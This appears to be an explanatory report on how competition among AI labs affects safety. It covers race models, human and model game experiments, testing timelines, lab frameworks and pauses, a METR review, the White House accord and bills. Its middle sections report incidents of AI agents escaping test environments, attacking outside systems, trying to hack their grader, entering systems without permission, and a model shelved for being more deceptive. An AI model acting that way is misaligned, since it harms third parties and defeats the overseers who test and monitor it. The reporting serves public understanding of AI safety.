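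They then looked for other patterns. These are weaker evidence, because searching through many possibilities can turn up a pattern by chance. The clearest was that people tended to copy their rivals' choices. In one version of the analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just made one.

The evidence that players make more unsafe choices when they fall behind is weaker, although the paper's title emphasizes falling behind. In one of the two most detailed versions of the analysis, players who were behind made more unsafe choices when both players had just been safe, but the result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). It was not significant in the other (p = 0.113), and in a simpler version the effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

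Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether people would have been more careful without one. It also put all the danger on the participants. A company whose product harms other people has less reason to be careful than they did.

### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) reported that language models playing the same game differed far more from one another than the human groups had. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 17% of the time, Claude Opus 5 33% and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 83%, compared with 56% for people. GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average, at 54%, but about half of its games fitted none of the common patterns of play.

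These choices may not reflect any understanding of the race. Pham and colleagues found that a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, could recall the rules 97% of the time, but could work out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. That model wasn't one of the seven they compared with people, so those seven may have understood the game better.

The wording of the prompt could also change the result. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. When the prompt described the company's executive as a risk-taker, those figures were 50% and 63%. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how AI systems would behave in a real race, and even weaker evidence about companies run by people.

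### Can competitors cooperate?

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, accept that competition can weaken safety but argue that companies can often overcome the problem. They identify five conditions that make cooperation easier. Apart from trust, each corresponds to a number in the first payoff table:

- **A large shared gain from cooperating.** Each company gets only $5 million more if both test than if both skip.
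- **A small loss if the other side cheats.** A company that tests alone gets $20 million instead of $40 million.
- **A small gain from cheating.** A company that skips the tests alone gets $55 million instead of $40 million.
- **A large shared loss if nobody cooperates.** If both skip the tests, each still gets $35 million.

The companies in the example would find it hard to cooperate, but they could change some of these numbers. Askell and colleagues suggest joint safety research, more outside oversight, and rewards for meeting safety standards. If the companies split the cost of the tests, for instance, each would save part of the $10 million.

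They also question whether being first is worth much. A later company can build on the leader's research, learn what customers want and wait until the rules are clear. If these benefits outweigh those of being first, a company has little reason to give up safety for speed. Companies may still feel rushed when the competition has no end point, especially when the gap between them is small.

People at these companies may also care about preventing harm for its own sake. Askell and colleagues assume that companies want only profit to study a bad case, but they don't think this is realistic. They warn that the assumption can become self-fulfilling, because people who expect their competitors to be ruthless have a reason to be ruthless too.

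### Is "arms race" the right term?

Talk of a race may have a similar effect. Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that it could undermine cooperation on responsible AI, a concern that Fernández Domingos and Han repeat. Han and colleagues also suggest that claims about how near the prize is could strongly influence how developers behave. In their model, unsafe work becomes more attractive when the prize seems near, so a false belief that it is near could do the same damage as a true one.

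The term "arms race" also suggests that each side threatens the other's security. Armstrong and colleagues use it for their model, although they say the model applies to any technology race that gives the winner a large advantage. The term fits companies poorly. A better image generator from Google threatens OpenAI's income but not its physical safety, and it benefits customers of both companies.

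The term fits countries better, though perhaps only one side has joined the race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that in 2024 a US government commission recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. But the paper argues that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". If that is right, American officials who say a race is already under way could help start one by giving China more reason to fear being left behind.

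The winner of such a race might also gain little, even if it kept control of the technology. Skeptics such as James Fearon and Paul Scharre, whom the paper cites, point out that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change much.

### How well do these models fit image generators?

Armstrong and colleagues' model fits image generators poorly because it assumes one winner and one possible disaster. The leading image generator has recently changed every few months, and the other companies have stayed in business. The model is still relevant in one way, because it suggests that a close race can become more dangerous when competitors know how strong their rivals are, and public leaderboards give image companies that knowledge.

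The contest in Gan's model is weaker for image generators because there is no final prize and a lead soon disappears, but the hazard externality is stronger. Each of Gan's three labs takes into account a third of the danger, while the developer of an image generator may take into account almost none of the harm to a stranger whose face appears in a fake nude picture.

Han and colleagues' model of a slower race, in which regular income matters more than a distant prize, fits image generation better. It suggests that the chance of being caught neglecting safety matters more than the speed of the race. But the model assumes that a developer loses its earnings after a setback. When people used Grok to undress others in photos, the victims suffered most of the harm, and the app's downloads rose.

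Suppose the companies in the payoff table bear very little of the harm, so that one that skips the tests expects to lose only $5 million. If both test, each still gets $40 million, but if both skip, each gets $45 million. They no longer face a prisoner's dilemma, because skipping the tests is better for both companies and only outsiders lose. Trust between the companies wouldn't help, since they could agree to skip the tests. Removing one company wouldn't help either, because a monopoly would also save $5 million by skipping them.

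In that situation, someone outside the industry has to change the companies' financial incentives. Suppose the law adds a $35 million fine for skipping the tests. With a competitor in the market, a company would still skip them unless it expected to lose more than $30 million by doing so. It already expects to lose $5 million, so it would have to expect more than $25 million in fines. That requires believing there is more than about a 71% chance of having to pay the fine.

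## Is the wider AI race weakening safety at the leading labs?

Competition has weakened some of the leading AI labs' safety promises, and the labs have given it as a reason. There is less evidence that competition has made their testing careless, and most of it concerns OpenAI. The labs also held back several powerful models in 2026, but the delays were short and voluntary.

### What image generators can tell us about the labs

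OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI build both image generators and general-purpose models, and the two kinds of work compete for the same staff and chips. During its "code red" in December 2025, for example, OpenAI moved resources to work on both ChatGPT's behavior and its image generator. The newest generators also use a language model to plan the picture, so they share some of its dangers. OpenAI therefore tested whether an image generator could help someone make a biological weapon.

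Progress in image generation is weak evidence about the labs' other work. An image generator that gains 100 points on an arena leaderboard hasn't become better at hacking, and fast progress doesn't show that a lab skipped safety tests. Anthropic, which is at the center of many disputes over AI safety, isn't among the main makers of image generators.

Mistakes with general-purpose models may also be harder to correct. OpenAI was able to tighten Sora's rules after people complained about the videos, but a model that attacks other companies' computers may do its damage before anyone notices, so testing before release matters more.

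### Less time for testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to examine new models, down from months (*OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*). Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one of them said some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. With o3, a later model, some testers had less than a week. People familiar with the tests blamed competitive pressure for the shorter testing time. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

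Automation could explain some of the difference, since a computer can run thousands of known tests overnight. It helps less with finding abilities that nobody has thought to test for, which took two months with GPT-4.

A more serious case came to light in September 2026. Two OpenAI employees had warned executives by email that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Straits Times. The employees said the company added no security measures in response.

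Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked several organizations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm of AI agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading their work. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, a direct competitor of OpenAI, but he urged every lab to act as if the incident had happened to it.

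The emails are good evidence that a deadline took priority over a safety concern. They are weaker evidence about competition, because a company can also set a deadline to please investors or keep to a plan. 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026) reports that Joshua Saxe of the security company Abundant Security said OpenAI's security was what one would expect from a lab that had grown very fast and cared more about beating rivals than protecting its own systems. Saxe is an outsider, but he made this judgment after researchers had found ways to read OpenAI's internal messages and code.

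It is also unclear whether more monitoring would have prevented the attacks. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, blames poor security and sloppy training that left the models inclined to behave this way. He added that other companies were not much better, according to 杨 (2026), in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and has slowed some of its research.

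Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed incidents of their own. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organizations' systems without permission. One explanation is that all the labs are rushing. Another is that even a lab that took its time wouldn't yet know how to train agents that reliably stay within their task. Every leading lab has competitors, so there is no lab without them to use as a comparison, and these incidents can't show which explanation matters more.

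### Promises that depend on rivals

The leading labs publish safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards each ability requires. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its *Preparedness Framework* that allows it to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the situation has changed, announce the adjustment and conclude that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain stricter than the other developer's. Anthropic's policy at the time had a similar clause.

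The reasoning resembles the case for opening DALL-E 2 to everyone once Stable Diffusion was freely available. But if every lab follows it, one careless release can lead them all to loosen their rules. OpenAI's promise to stay stricter than the rival would limit this loosening but not prevent it. The clause doesn't loosen any rules until OpenAI uses it, but it undoubtedly exists because of competition.

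In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Since 2023 its policy had required it to stop training more capable models if the necessary safeguards weren't ready. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense for the company to bind itself this way while competitors raced ahead.

This is the clearest case of competition weakening a safety measure at a leading lab, because the company said so itself. The case doesn't show that Anthropic's models became more dangerous that month. A promise to stop matters only when the lab reaches the point where it would have to stop, which is also when the promise would be hardest to keep. Anthropic can still choose to pause, but outsiders can no longer hold it to a rule it wrote in advance.

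### Do the labs compete on safety?

Competition can also push safety standards up, which Amodei calls a race to the top. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes this effect in hiring. Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done this, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

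The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likes this effect but says that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise its safety practices for that reason, which would lead other companies to overestimate how much the practices matter in hiring. His larger objection, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), is that Anthropic encourages its rivals to build powerful AI faster as well as more carefully. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead gives a company more influence over the others but also speeds up the field.

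The AI Safety Index gives a rough idea of how the companies compare. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against a race to superintelligence, publishes it. For the December 2025 edition, the institute gathered public documents and companies' survey answers on 35 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, current harms and governance. Eight independent experts graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged the grades.

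| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C− | C |
| xAI | D | D |
| Meta | D | D |
| Z.ai | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D |
| Alibaba | | D− |

Over five months of intense competition, four of the seven companies graded in both editions improved and none got worse. This is weak evidence against the idea that competition steadily lowers standards. But the indicators changed slightly between editions, and a company can raise its grade by publishing more documents without making its models safer. In December, no company scored above a D for its plans to control AI far more capable than people.

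The gap between companies is more informative than the trend. Anthropic and xAI competed in the same market, yet their grades were more than a full letter apart. Competition alone can't explain that gap, or why only xAI let its users undress people in photos on such a scale.

Anthropic has drawn criticism despite being ahead of the others. On November 18, 2026, a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, called it "not a safe AI company." The statement criticizes Anthropic for warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and its organizers also cite the February decision on pauses. By November 24, the statement had more than 1,000 signatures, according to the center's newsletter. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

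The signatures show widespread distrust, but they are not a test of Anthropic's models. The statement's claim about racing is the easiest to check, because Amodei doesn't deny that Anthropic tries to stay at the front. He thinks its influence on other companies is worth the extra speed, and the signers reject that trade-off.

### Models held back

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organizations because it was unusually good at hacking. These organizations could use it to find and fix flaws in their own software before similar models became widely available. Epoch AI later reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

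On June 9 Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. By then the company had gone about two months without selling its strongest kind of model to most customers. Competition didn't prevent this, perhaps because Anthropic had an unusually large lead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, a team that is far ahead can take more precautions without losing. The restriction also brought Anthropic publicity and close contact with important customers, so its net cost may have been smaller than the lost sales.

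In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. The model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorized to do, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized by Reuters. OpenAI also paused training of its most advanced models, 凤凰网 reports.

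OpenAI did not release the model, though a company that cared only about staying ahead probably would have. OpenAI had just been through the Hugging Face incident, and another one could have driven away customers or led to new laws. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited only about a month longer than planned. Google had been in a similar position in 2024, when it stopped Gemini from drawing people for six months after a public embarrassment.

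Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". That suggests he thought the pressures on a public company could interfere with them. Basu (2026) notes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that OpenAI was meanwhile seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who may also expect fast growth.

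### What a six-week delay achieves

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to projects that included alignment, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

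Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If Anthropic had a three-month lead, for example, the delay would use up almost half of it.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, adds that this is probably slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so much of the progress isn't lost. Anthropic loses more than ten times as much time against its rivals as the delay adds before dangerous AI arrives.

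Anthropic is also experimenting with a waiting period. After finishing a new frontier model, it will wait 14 days before using it for research on more capable models. Amodei wants a law that would make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model helps to build a better one. Lifland gives these median estimates of the effect if the wait applied throughout the period of rapid progress:

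| Waiting period | Delay until AI matches the best human AI researchers | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3½ to 5 months |

Using the AI Futures Project's model, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The estimate for the 60-day wait assumes that it began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous.

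In September, Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The 60-day wait would provide about a third of a year. Both estimates depend on the same forecasting model, whose results are described as highly uncertain. But the true figure would have to be about three times as large to reach even the low end of Amodei's range.

None of these numbers measures how well a company uses the time. If six weeks of security work stopped someone from stealing the new model, it could be worth far more than a postponement of two or three days. That benefit would come from the work, though, and a company could do much of the work without delaying anything if it assigned enough people early enough.

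Competition also affects how long a delay Anthropic is willing to accept. Amodei compares the six weeks with Anthropic's lead over its rivals, which implies that a much longer delay would be hard to justify unless they slowed down too. The political scientist Dave Karpf doubts that the company can judge this fairly. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he agrees with Amodei that a commercial race is dangerous but points out that Anthropic is currently winning it. In a shorter post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he adds that Amodei wasn't concerned enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares.

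### An outside check on Anthropic

Most of what the public knows about the labs' precautions comes from the labs. An exception is *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which here means a model pursuing goals its developers didn't intend.

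METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

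That reassurance rests mainly on the models' limited ability, which Anthropic and its rivals are working to overcome. If the next generation is much more capable and the safeguards stay the same, the argument for low risk will no longer hold. The review is a good reason for Anthropic to delay its next model while it works on alignment, although Amodei didn't present it as the cause in his announcement.

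The review doesn't show that competition weakened Anthropic's safeguards. Methods for detecting misalignment are still poor everywhere, so a lab with no rivals might have written an equally unconvincing report. Competition does, however, make it harder to wait for better methods. Anthropic also let an outside group see material it had kept from the public and criticize its conclusions, which a company intent on hiding its weaknesses would have avoided.

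### An accord without penalties

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to Mascellino, the accord calls for four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use
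- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

On December 3 the administration's AI task force and the companies agreed on the first deadlines. The companies are to have internal safety teams and outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that board reviews are also to be set up in January. So the companies have to hire auditors a month before the standards are due, and the auditors will at first have little to measure the companies against.

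The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the same approach of working with the companies rather than regulating them. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start".

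An agreement among rivals could help with the problem competition creates, since a company may be willing to pay for audits if it knows the others are paying too. But a company that breaks the accord risks only its reputation. Karpf makes this point about Amodei's comparison of outside AI evaluators with bank supervisors. Supervisors influence banks because the government can impose serious penalties, and the evaluators have no such power behind them. The accord also leaves each company free to go as fast as it likes, so Gan expects it won't slow the race.

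Nor does the accord cover everyone. Microsoft, which trains its own models, isn't among the six signatories, and neither is any Chinese developer.

The accord followed a series of incidents in which AI models broke into outside systems, and its text refers to models that do this, so it would be a mistake to attribute the accord itself to competition. But competition may have influenced what it left out. A company that doesn't expect its rivals to slow down has little reason to volunteer for a limit on how fast it develops AI, and an administration that wants the United States to dominate AI has little reason to ask for one.

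### Bills before Congress

A law could punish any company that cut corners, which the accord doesn't do. By December 4, 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, described in Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), but none is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

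| Proposal | Main difference from the others |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Places government evaluators inside companies and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The MONITOR Act would make it less tempting to shorten tests, since a company that rushed would still have to wait for approval. But it could also create a race to get into the regulator's queue first. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing the problem Gan describes, because it could slow every American lab at once. It would also make developers liable for some of the harm their models do to other people, which would give them more reason to consider that harm in their decisions. But most of its measures would take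 18 months to start.

Amodei supports laws of this kind. His five principles are risk assessments, mandatory testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, a waiting period before new models help with AI research, and government power to set the pace of frontier AI development. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes with approval. Such rules would put Anthropic at less of a disadvantage than acting alone, because its competitors would have to follow them too. They might even give it an advantage, since it has already begun to work with embedded evaluators. This is a reason to have someone other than Anthropic write the rules, though it doesn't make them bad.

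### Would slowing down help China?

The most common argument against slowing down is that China would catch up. Amodei uses a version of this argument to reject a complete pause, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also thinks that stopping would be infeasible and would give up great benefits. He estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

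That lead limits how much time American companies could take on their own. Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day waiting period would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3½ to 5 months. If Chinese developers kept their present pace, the delay could use up from about 30% to more than 80% of the lead.

Amodei argues that the American lead over China is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and that the United States can protect it in other ways. He wants to keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China while seeking cooperation on safety. Concern about China can also be a reason for caution. If someone stole the weights of the best American model and gave them to a Chinese developer, the lead would disappear at once, so a six-week delay to improve security might protect more of the lead than it loses.

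The AI Futures Project thinks the American lead over China is too short to solve the problem. Lifland writes that making the risk very small would take many years, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. The group would pause American AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate. If China kept racing, American labs would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead. In July the group had proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 and spreading power among more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

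The weakness of this plan is that a pause would use up some of the lead before anyone knew whether China would agree. During the negotiations, each side would also have to check that the other wasn't secretly continuing. Amodei's plan, however, works only if a few months are enough. He believes that careful work can make the risks very small, but METR's review suggests that even Anthropic can't yet show convincingly that its present models are aligned.

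It is also uncertain whether China is determined to race for superintelligence. If it isn't, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests, American companies are hurrying mainly because of one another. The two governments took a small step towards finding out in September, when the White House moved to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed this in a footnote to his second essay.
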